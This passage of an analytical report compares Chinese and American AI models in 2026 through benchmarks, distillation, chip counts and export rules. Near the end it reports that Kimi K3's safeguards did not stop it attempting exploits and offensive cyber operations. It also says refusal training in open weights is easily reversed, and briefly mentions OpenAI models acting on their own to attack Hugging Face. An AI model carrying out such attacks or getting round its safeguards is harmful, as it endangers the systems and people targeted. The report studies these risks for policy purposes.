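Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is a good test of these measures because many people examined it within days of its launch on 16 July 2026. It came first in Arena's ranking for front-end coding, where models build web pages, according to News Anyway's *Kimi K3 AI Model Rattles Markets and Splits Expert Opinion* (2026). It came third on an index that the company Artificial Analysis compiles from a range of tests. Moonshot itself said K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, which was a more modest claim than some headlines made.

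K3 did much worse on other tests. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. K3 solved about 39% of the Tier 4 problems, while some American models solved nearly 90%.

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a similar divide in hacking. One of its tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code on the target. K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never reached the final stage, which the American models reached on about 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

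In another test, the models attacked a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models averaged between 28 and 29, though K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Nobody was defending the network, so the result is good evidence that K3 could break into a small, poorly protected system, but it doesn't show that K3 could break into a well-guarded one.

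The gap of 44 percentage points on ExploitBench may represent only a few months of work. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had published a score of 40.7% for GPT-5.5, which came out in April. K3 scored lower, so its lag on this test was probably at least three months. But K3 did better than GLM-5.2, and CAISI had matched GLM-5.2's overall hacking ability to that of an American model from February. That suggests a lag of no more than about five months. This estimate is rough because the testers may have changed their set-up between the two reports, as GLM-5.2's score rose from 21.4% to 24.4%.

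The same model can also lag by different amounts on two broad indexes. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, found that K3 was about 1.5 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index but about five months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to scaling01, the Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agents and short coding problems, where K3 is strong, and measures everyday usefulness more than general ability.

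The ECI works much like CAISI's method but estimates two numbers for each benchmark: the ability a model needs to score 50%, and how sharply scores rise as ability increases. In effect, a benchmark that separates strong models from weak ones counts for more than one that barely distinguishes them. The index doesn't require every model to take every test, which makes it easier to compare models released years apart.

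Epoch AI's figures for an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.6, show how uncertain the results still are. K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 three days later. But K2.6's range of plausible scores, 148.4 to 159.3, included GPT-5.5's central score. The estimated lag also depends on which American model K2.6 is compared with, because none has exactly the same score. The first to pass it was Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, which implies a lag of five months. GPT-5, released that August, scored just below K2.6 and would imply a lag of more than eight months.

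In scaling01's analysis, K3 matched an American model from about five months earlier. The analysis's trend lines projected that Chinese models would reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, in March 2027, a lag of 11 months. This projected lag is longer because American scores had been rising faster. It is also less certain because it depends on both countries' trends continuing.

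### Why good scores do not always carry over

Developers choose which results to publish, so even accurate results can make a model look better than it is. Moonshot reported 35 benchmarks for K3, which beat Fable 5 on 12 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or the ability to act as an agent, and none tested hacking, biology or the handling of very long documents. According to CAISI, DeepSeek's benchmarks for V4 Pro, taken alone, suggest that it was about two months behind. That is less than the lag DeepSeek itself acknowledged.

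Z.ai made a bolder claim for GLM-5.2, placing its coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. Both claims could be accurate for the tests they were based on.

Companies also train their models for the tests they expect them to face. *GLM-5.3*, a post in Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, says many companies buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. It describes this as standard across much of the industry, including at American companies, and does not accuse Z.ai of faking its scores. A company that works hard on ten popular tests will often build a model that does better on those tests than on similar work.

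A more serious possibility is that the test questions are in the training data. A developer who collects text from across the internet may include a public benchmark's answers by accident. Testers guard against this with held-out benchmarks, whose questions they keep private. In CAISI's PortBench, one such benchmark, models must rewrite a program in another programming language.

V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing real software faults, but only 44% on PortBench. GPT-5.5 scored 81% and 78%. V4 Pro's larger drop could be a sign of contamination, meaning that it had seen the public questions. But CAISI also tested GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper and weaker OpenAI model, and its scores were almost the same as V4 Pro's, at 73% and 41%. PortBench may be harder, so that models of this strength do badly on it whether or not they have seen SWE-Bench. V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini also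 tied at 32% on a public set of hacking challenges. Contamination may have raised some of V4 Pro's scores, but these figures don't show that it did.

The same pattern appeared in 2025. In an earlier evaluation by CAISI, Moonshot's K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, 93.1% to 91.8%, but solved only 40% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. Scores in competition mathematics are a poor guide to whether a model can complete a long practical task.

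Arena ranks models by users' votes. Someone comparing two web pages there can see which looks better and whether the buttons work, but probably won't read the code or check whether another programmer could maintain it. K3's first place is good evidence that it makes attractive web pages, which is a commercially useful skill. But scaling01 also credits K3 with a less visible skill, writing efficient code for AI chips. K3 and Fable 5 led on KernelBench, which tests this.

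### What distillation does to scores

Distillation could make a Chinese model look closer to the frontier than it is. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) described a report in which Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic judged these exchanges to be attempts at distillation, which break its terms of service.

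A White House memorandum of April 2026 argued that models made this way do not match the original's full performance but "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". This is plausible because a company that collects millions of answers to coding problems will improve its model at coding, and perhaps at little else. According to ChinaTalk, MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the exchanges and concentrated on coding by agents. Coding is also where Chinese models are closest to American ones. K3 is strong in web design and weak in exploits and research mathematics, which fits the same explanation.

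But they fit other explanations too. Customers pay for coding, so a company with few chips might concentrate on it even if it had never used another company's model. The theory also does not fit GLM-5.2 well. If distillation and training for tests had mainly raised its scores on popular benchmarks, it should have lagged more on hacking, for which Z.ai published no results. CAISI instead found a lag of four months on hacking and six overall. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) used the hacking ability of an earlier Z.ai model, GLM 5.1, to argue that the White House's claim was out of date.

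Analysts also disagree about how much real ability distillation adds. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, estimated that America's advantage in computing power alone should put it about 13 months ahead, and that distillation recovered about six and a half of those months for Chinese companies. The remaining lead would be close to the one testers observe, which gives the estimate some support but doesn't strongly confirm it, since the institute had little direct evidence. ChinaTalk suspects that Chinese companies gain more than this from following the leaders, because they can also copy published methods and buy training materials after the price has fallen.

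Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is more cautious. It argues that the exchanges Anthropic reported had a very mixed effect, and notes that much distillation is routine work such as cleaning up existing data.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, treat Chinese models' abilities as a mixture of home-grown and American-derived parts, which benchmarks cannot separate. Events may soon provide a better test. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new safeguards have cut the data distillers can collect from its models by 90% to 99%. If distillation was doing much of the work, Chinese companies should fall further behind over the next year, though tighter limits on their access to chips would have the same effect.

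### Criticisms of CAISI

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which restricts sales of AI chips to China. A finding that Chinese models are well behind could help the department argue that its restrictions work, so readers have good reason to check it more carefully than one from a neutral body.

Outsiders cannot check some of the evidence. CAISI has not published PortBench, and only a few people can see ARC-AGI-2's semi-private questions. These are two of the tests on which V4 Pro did worst, and neither Z.ai nor DeepSeek can rerun them to look for a mistake. A test is no longer held-out once everyone can read it, so testers have to choose between protecting the questions and letting others verify the result. CAISI could reduce the problem by letting an independent group run PortBench in confidence.

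CAISI says it committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance and did not choose them by their results. This safeguard is important because an agency that ran 50 tests and published the 16 worst for DeepSeek could produce almost any lag it wanted. The original choice could still be biased. For example, an agency worried about hacking will include hacking tests, and V4 Pro was weak in that area.

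Other details suggest that CAISI tried to test Chinese models fairly. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the score DeepSeek had reported on a public science test, which makes a technical fault less likely. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it used a prompt from Z.ai that raised the scores by 5% to 10%. In the same assessment, CAISI called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release, which it would be unlikely to publish if it only wanted to belittle Chinese AI.

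The evaluations also have technical weaknesses. V4 Pro's score of 32% on the hacking challenges is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of them and used its statistical model to estimate the rest. The K3 assessment does not name the American models that averaged 76.2%, as Shen (2026) noted in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The testers also switched off those models' outer layers of safeguards, which is reasonable for measuring what a model can do, but members of the public could not have got the same results from them.

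CAISI's cost comparison has been criticized separately because it compared V4 Pro with only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. CAISI had excluded American models that performed significantly worse or cost significantly more per unit of text. The price criterion removed the models that would have made V4 Pro look much cheaper.

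UK AISI compared V4 Pro with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and found a much larger cost gap. On hacking tasks that both models solved reliably, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. CAISI's choice of GPT-5.4 mini is defensible, because it had a similar overall score to V4 Pro and a customer who needs this level of ability would look for the cheapest model that provides it. But UK AISI's figures are a better measure of how much Chinese companies have undercut the leading American ones.

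The best answer to the charge that CAISI is biased is that others have reached similar conclusions. Epoch AI, which is not part of any government, found an average lag of seven months using different tests and a slightly different method. UK AISI's range of four to seven months is lower than CAISI's eight for V4 Pro, but it covers only hacking, where CAISI's own figure for GLM-5.2 is four. One could reasonably suspect CAISI of exaggerating by a month or two, but all these results would be much harder to explain if Chinese models had caught up.

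### The gap at the end of 2026

The two December estimates both put the lag at between six and seven months, but they may not be independent, because ChinaTalk starts from Epoch's average, which covers the years up to 2025. ChinaTalk would add about two months because American companies often delay releasing their models.

There are signs that the gap has grown since the summer. In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. That was lower than the 57 the older K3 had scored in July, because Artificial Analysis had changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models did less well, including one for how often a model makes things up. The 18-point gap on the new index is therefore not directly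 comparable with the gap in July.

Tom's Hardware suggests that chip restrictions and defences against distillation could widen the lag to nine months, from the three to six that Mozilla estimated in September. The nine-month figure is a forecast, not a measurement. The article also describes Epoch's October finding as a six-to-seven-month gap in "intelligence", but the finding was about cybersecurity.

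Hacking scores may soon become a poor guide to how far behind Chinese companies are. Moonshot and Tencent have said that they deliberately limited their newest models' hacking ability, so a low score could mean that a company chose not to build the skill. UK AISI had already warned in July that the short lag it had found did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps in hacking that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

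The American frontier has also been moving faster. On Epoch's index, the best OpenAI models gained about eight points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 scored 160 in June 2026, and its successor Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That is 14 points in about five months. A company six months behind would trail by about six points at the earlier pace and about 17 at the later one.

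## Estimating chips, training compute and unreleased models

Benchmarks measure only models that outsiders can use. To judge what Chinese companies could build next, or may already have built in private, analysts count chips and estimate how much computation those chips can do. These estimates can be quite precise for a single well-documented model, but they are rough guesses for the whole country.

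### Training compute and the DeepSeek V3 example

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Anyone can estimate it from two numbers that developers sometimes publish:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and fragments of words in the training text. For each token, the model multiplies every active parameter by a number and adds the result to a total, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The formula counts only active parameters because many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which run only a few specialised parts for each token.

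DeepSeek gave both numbers for its V3 model in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek also reported using 2.79 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). That is about 10 billion seconds of chip time, so each chip averaged about 330 trillion operations a second. The chips were Nvidia H800s, which can in theory do about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Running at a sixth of top speed is plausible, because chips lose time waiting for data and some of V3's training was done at higher precision, which is slower.

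This check would expose an impossibly low figure. If DeepSeek had reported a tenth as many GPU-hours, each chip would have had to run faster than its maximum speed. But the check can't rule out that DeepSeek used more chip time than it reported. If it had used twice the reported hours, the chips would have run at about a twelfth of their top speed, which is inefficient but possible.

DeepSeek calculated its famous cost of $5.576 million for one training run by multiplying the GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The figure leaves out salaries, the extra training that turned V3 into R1 and, as DeepSeek wrote, earlier research and experiments. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that the final run may be a fifth or less of the computing a company uses to develop a model. At that ratio, developing V3 would have taken at least $28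 million of chip time.

The run is also weak evidence of how many chips DeepSeek had. It used 2,048 chips for less than two months, but DeepSeek's parent company had reportedly owned 10,000 older Nvidia chips since 2022.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1, which performed about as well or slightly worse but took 30.84 million GPU-hours, 11 times as many. The paper notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers, but the formula predicts a gap of about this size. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. DeepSeek's achievement was to get such good performance from so few active parameters.

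### What developers disclose about newer models

DeepSeek has become less open about its hardware. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the larger V4 model's size as 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. But Chris McGuire notes in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) that DeepSeek did not name the chips it used for training. McGuire, who favours tighter export controls, reports that US officials say the company used smuggled Nvidia Blackwells, a newer generation that it could not legally buy, but outsiders can't check this.

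Reuters reported that DeepSeek did some of V4's training on Huawei's Ascend chips. In a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia chips. Cunningham calculates that these could serve DeepSeek's users and do much of the refinement that follows the main training run, but finds no proof that DeepSeek used them for the main run. Both reports could be right if DeepSeek used Nvidia chips for the main run and Huawei chips for the rest.

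Meituan, the food-delivery company, disclosed much more about LongCat 2.0. The model has about 48 billion active parameters and was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens, which implies about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, three times V3's total. Meituan said it used more than 50,000 Chinese chips, each with less memory than an H800's 80 gigabytes, but did not name the type. Cunningham therefore ruled out Huawei's newer Ascends, which have at least 112 gigabytes, and concluded that the chips were probably 910Bs or something similar. Meituan did not disclose how long the run took or how often the chips failed, so outsiders cannot tell how efficient it was.

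Moonshot has said that Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, but not how many tokens it was trained on. If Moonshot used 35 trillion tokens, as Meituan did, the formula gives about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Cunningham's figure is 2.4 × 10²⁵). The estimate would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ with 20 trillion tokens and 3.1 × 10²⁵ with 50 trillion.

Even the highest of these is less than a third of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold above which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a model. People have since used that number as shorthand for "frontier". A study that selected models by this threshold would leave out K3, although one index ranked K3 third in the world.

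### Adding up a country's chips

Analysts estimate China's total computing power by adding chips from four sources: legal imports, smuggling, domestic production and rental abroad. They convert the chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. The fullest public estimate is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from spring 2026. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a second estimate for smuggling, and King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) gives one for rentals.

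| Source of computing power | ChinaTalk's estimate | ChinaTalk's range | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million | Epoch AI: 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | King: 670,000 to 9 million |
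| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

Legal imports are the easiest to count because Nvidia and AMD publish their accounts. The United States banned sales of the most powerful chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed versions for China that complied, such as the H800, but the United States tightened the rules a year later. The next version, the H20, was on sale until April 2025. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because they are slow at arithmetic. ChinaTalk notes that an H20 may be better than an H100 at running a finished model, so the unit understates how useful these chips are to a company with many users.

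Legal imports could have jumped in 2026, but as late as April Nvidia had earned nothing from sales of the H200, a stronger chip, to China, according to the newsletter AI Central. The United States had begun to consider applications to export the H200 case by case in January, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. By early March Nvidia had made about 250,000 of them for Chinese customers, the Institute for Progress reports, with more than half as much computing power as all the chips China had legally imported. But Beijing told companies to use Nvidia's chips only in their overseas operations, while Washington required H200s sold to China to stay there.

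Huawei made more than three-quarters of the Chinese chips in ChinaTalk's count. Estimates of its output depend on which part analysts think is scarcest. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculated that China's leading chip factories could make tens of millions of Huawei's Ascend processors a year if they made nothing else. But each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI thinks a shortage will keep Huawei's 2026 output below 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power. The Institute for Progress expects output of only 1% to 2% of American production, according to testimony published by the Hudson Institute.

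### Smuggled and rented chips

Smugglers don't publish sales figures, so Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. First, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on the way to legitimate buyers, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undiscovered cases, which raised the estimate to about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the likely sales of each, which gave about 700,000. The similar results lend the estimates some support, but both methods rely partly on the same press reports.

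The biggest unknown is what share of smuggling investigators discover. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, based partly on research into tax evasion, but it thinks the true figure could be from 10% to 80%. ChinaTalk raised its smuggling estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 because of one case, in which American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware.

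Customs records provide some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the difference, but so might customs errors.

Chinese companies rented chips openly, and most lawyers thought this was legal. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in South-East Asian data centres, and that Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwells through a Japanese provider. King's lower figure for rentals is the sum of reported deals like these. The upper figure of 9 million is roughly all the computing power that anyone could rent commercially, and King thinks the true number is near the bottom of the range. Cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese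 customers, and the four largest American ones would not tell ChinaTalk when it asked.

In ChinaTalk's figures, rentals and smuggling contribute about equally to the uncertainty. The gap between the low and high estimates is 1.2 million for rentals and 1.15 million for smuggling, compared with 540,000 for Chinese-made chips and 175,000 for legal imports. Rentals are probably the larger problem, though, because King's work shows there is little evidence for any upper limit on them.

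ChinaTalk added the four low estimates to get the bottom of its total range and the four high estimates to get the top. But all four estimates are unlikely to be too high, or too low, at once. If their errors are independent, a rough calculation gives a narrower range of about 2.2 to 4.0 million.

A second article in ChinaTalk estimated how much computing Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also got about 2.8 million. Its author calls the method less precise, so the match only modestly supports the first estimate. A reader of the original article pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals 800,000 H100s if officials counted 8-bit operations, or 1.6 million if they counted 16-bit ones. The higher figure is close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counted inside China.

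Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power vary widely depending on what they include. Epoch AI put it at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million chips inside China, including smuggled ones, is about 9% of the 20 million sold worldwide. Adding rented chips brings the share to 14%.

### The November 2026 rule on renting chips

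On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting these rentals. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get round chip export limits. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

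A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it uses advanced American chips to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. BIS set the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,980 × 8, or nearly 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s. Data centres that share work count as one towards the limit.

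At the efficiency DeepSeek reported, 750 H100s could repeat V3's main training run in about five months. A run the size of K3's would take nearly three years. The limit therefore allows small experiments and the running of finished models, but not the training of a new flagship.

A new rule should help the US government learn more about who rents chips. Chip suppliers must now get records of how foreign data centres check their customers, including whether Chinese companies own those customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers must treat a data centre's refusal as a warning sign. The rule also covers computing that someone else uses to train a model for a Chinese company, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. Outside researchers will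 benefit only if officials publish some of what they find.

The rule could also make some activity harder to see. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS argues that renting advanced chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. That position gives data centres a reason to keep quiet about past customers. If legal rentals become scarce, Chinese companies will have more reason to buy smuggled chips, which leave no customer accounts.

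The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, reports that Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One source said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot reportedly expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all its overseas computing power. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then arrive around mid-2027.

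The rule cannot have caused much of Z.ai's delay so far, because it took effect only in the month the model was due. One source blamed the delay partly on better American safeguards against distillation. Moonshot's longer interval is a worst-case forecast. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue. BIS will decide each case separately, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

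Moonshot's dependence on foreign data centres also casts doubt on ChinaTalk's assumption that delays in sending data over long distances would probably stop Chinese companies from using rented chips for large training runs. Reuters' source said Moonshot rents computing power to train its models and prefers overseas providers. The distance to Beijing hardly matters, because a company can send its training data abroad once and the chips there can then exchange results with each other.

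The effect will vary by company. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba relied more on overseas Nvidia chips than developers that mix Nvidia and Chinese hardware. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on its chips, but these are much further behind Nvidia's for training models than for running them. Cunningham estimates that one of Nvidia's recent GB300s does the work of eight to ten Huawei Ascends in training, but only three to five when answering users.

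### Models that companies have not released

Tang Jie, chief scientist of Z.ai, warned in January 2026 that the American lead might be growing unnoticed, because US companies had many unreleased models. Carlos Perez, of the American security company TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that China also runs models that are not public, so the real gap could be smaller or larger than it looks.

A simple sum shows how both could be right:

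internal gap = public gap + American delay − Chinese delay

The gap between released American and Chinese models matches the gap between their internal models only if companies in both countries wait equally long to release a finished model. Suppose released Chinese models are six months behind American ones, the usual estimate. If American companies hold their best models back for three months and Chinese companies for one, the internal gap is eight months. If the delays are reversed, it is four months.

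The available evidence suggests that American companies wait longer than Chinese ones before releasing their models. They have more computing power to spare for models they don't sell. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). Lin added that serving customers already took up most of what Chinese companies had. Many of those companies also depend on new releases to attract users and investors, which gives them a reason not to hold models back.

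This argument is weaker for Alibaba and ByteDance, which have other large businesses and so could wait. Chinese companies may also delay a release because they lack the chips to offer it. DeepSeek admitted that it could not provide V4 Pro to most customers for this reason, according to CFR. Then the company's best model may be stronger than anything the public can easily use, without anyone trying to hide it.

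Details of unreleased models sometimes leak. Reuters' sources gave the size of GLM-5.5 and the likely timing of Kimi K4 before either came out. Such leaks are more likely from a start-up with many investors than from a state laboratory.

### Could China have a hidden state programme?

Some people worry that the Chinese government or military is secretly training a model stronger than any the companies have released. There is no direct public evidence of this, but the state has the means to start such a programme. RAND describes state-backed laboratories that train their own models and a national network meant to pool computing power from public and private data centres. China can also build very large computers for science. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) notes that China's LineShine machine entered the TOP500 list of supercomputers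 at number one in June 2026.

Chip counts can't rule out a moderately large programme. Cunningham estimates that developing a model like K3 mostly on Chinese hardware would take 50,000 to 100,000 of Huawei's newest chips for much of a year. That is roughly 25,000 to 50,000 H100-equivalents, or 1% to 3% of the computing power that ChinaTalk counted inside China. The uncertainty about smuggled chips alone is more than 20 times as large.

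Such a programme would also fit into one building. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) tracks a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia using satellite photographs of its cooling towers, water vapour and parked cars. Epoch AI expects one building there to hold about 76,000 of the newest Ascend chips by early 2028. Satellite photographs can show that such a building is running, but not who is using the chips or what for.

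A secret programme to overtake the Americans would be much harder to hide. The Inner Mongolian site has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. Matching Colossus 2 would take nearly two-thirds of the AI chips that ChinaTalk counted in China. The government would have to take most of those chips from companies that already complain of shortages, and many employees, suppliers and investors would notice.

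Procurement evidence is thin, partly because foreigners have lost access to many Chinese tenders. The Carnegie Endowment reports that at least 11 state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. If the state had a large secret stock of advanced chips, these entities would have had less reason to look abroad. But state-linked entities are not necessarily military, and a secret programme would be unlikely to publish tenders.

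The Chinese military's use of commercial models is also slight evidence against the existence of a much stronger secret one. The People's Liberation Army has used DeepSeek in modernising its health services, according to an analysis that The Cipher Brief cites. But an army with a far better model might still use a free one for hospital work, so this is little evidence of what it uses for weapons or intelligence.

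Specialists are not very confident in these estimates. ChinaTalk considers its national total accurate only to within a factor of ten. Perez said that outsiders had limited visibility, but did not guess whether their estimates were too high or too low. Neither gave a probability that a hidden programme exists. A secret model about as good as the best released Chinese models seems possible, but one ahead of the American frontier seems unlikely.

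The military may not need to train its own model. It can download K3 or V4, adapt it with classified data and run it on its own machines without telling the developer or the public. This would take far fewer chips than training a model from scratch. The result's usefulness would depend on things that chip counts and benchmarks don't measure. Aaron Estes, a former American defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster, has better operational data and connects them better to command systems.

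## What safety analysis misses when it covers only Western developers

A safety study that leaves out Chinese companies can still be right about Western ones. But people make mistakes when they use its findings to judge how well safeguards protect the public, decide whether a company should hold back a model, or describe the whole industry.

### Safeguards that an attacker can avoid

Developers of closed models often find that a model could be dangerous on its own and then argue that their safeguards make it safe enough to release. Meta did this with its Muse Wonder models in October 2026. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that Meta could not rule out a high risk of chemical and biological misuse without safeguards, but rated the risk moderate or lower with them.

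That rating may be right for Meta's own service, but the danger to the public also depends on what else an attacker can use. Suppose a closed model's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 people who try to misuse it. If another company releases an equally capable open-weight model with no working safeguards, all 100 can use that model instead. The closed model's safeguards work as well as before but now prevent very little harm. They have delayed the misuse by roughly the time open-weight models took to catch up.

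UK AISI applies this reasoning to hacking. It treats the lag as the time defenders have to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same protection. In July 2026 it put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, concludes that the gap between AI that companies can control and AI that spreads freely is shrinking. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models and so has a commercial interest in this argument, but the measurements are UK AISI's.

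The developer of a closed model can monitor and ban users, fix a safeguard that someone has defeated, and withdraw the model. A company that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up these options for every downloaded copy. It can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but UK AISI notes that people with the weights can often reverse this training easily.

Attackers may not have needed to remove Kimi K3's safeguards to use it for cyberattacks. When UK AISI and CAISI tested the model in July 2026, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, so the testers were not using a modified copy. The company later published the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed, but licence terms are unlikely to deter criminals.

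The assessment does not show how much better American safeguards are, because the testers did not check whether the public versions of the American models would have refused the same requests.

K3, which Moonshot gave away, was also much weaker at hacking than the best American models. Moonshot says it has since limited the offensive abilities of a newer model. This doesn't affect the copies of K3 already in circulation, but K3 will matter less as defenders fix the weaknesses it can exploit.

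American safeguards may have helped keep K3 weak at advanced offensive tasks. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 largely on answers from Anthropic's Claude, which blocks advanced offensive requests, so the training data would have contained few examples of such work. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. If The Decoder's explanation is right, safeguards on a closed model can slow the spread of a dangerous skill as well as stop individual users. But the explanation depends on an unproven accusation, and K3's results have other possible explanations.

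Open-weight models also help defenders. According to The Decoder, the model-sharing company Hugging Face used open-weight models in July 2026 to fight off an attack by OpenAI models that had been acting on their own. An organisation can run an open-weight model without sending sensitive data to a supplier, and the developer cannot change or withdraw it later. UK AISI uses such models for some of its safety research.

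An assessor should therefore compare a closed model with the strongest downloadable one, whoever made it. Meta has also released an open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, which it calls the most capable from any American company, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. But the strongest open-weight models have recently been Chinese, so a study that excludes Chinese companies will probably leave out the most relevant comparison.

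### Company policies that depend on competitors

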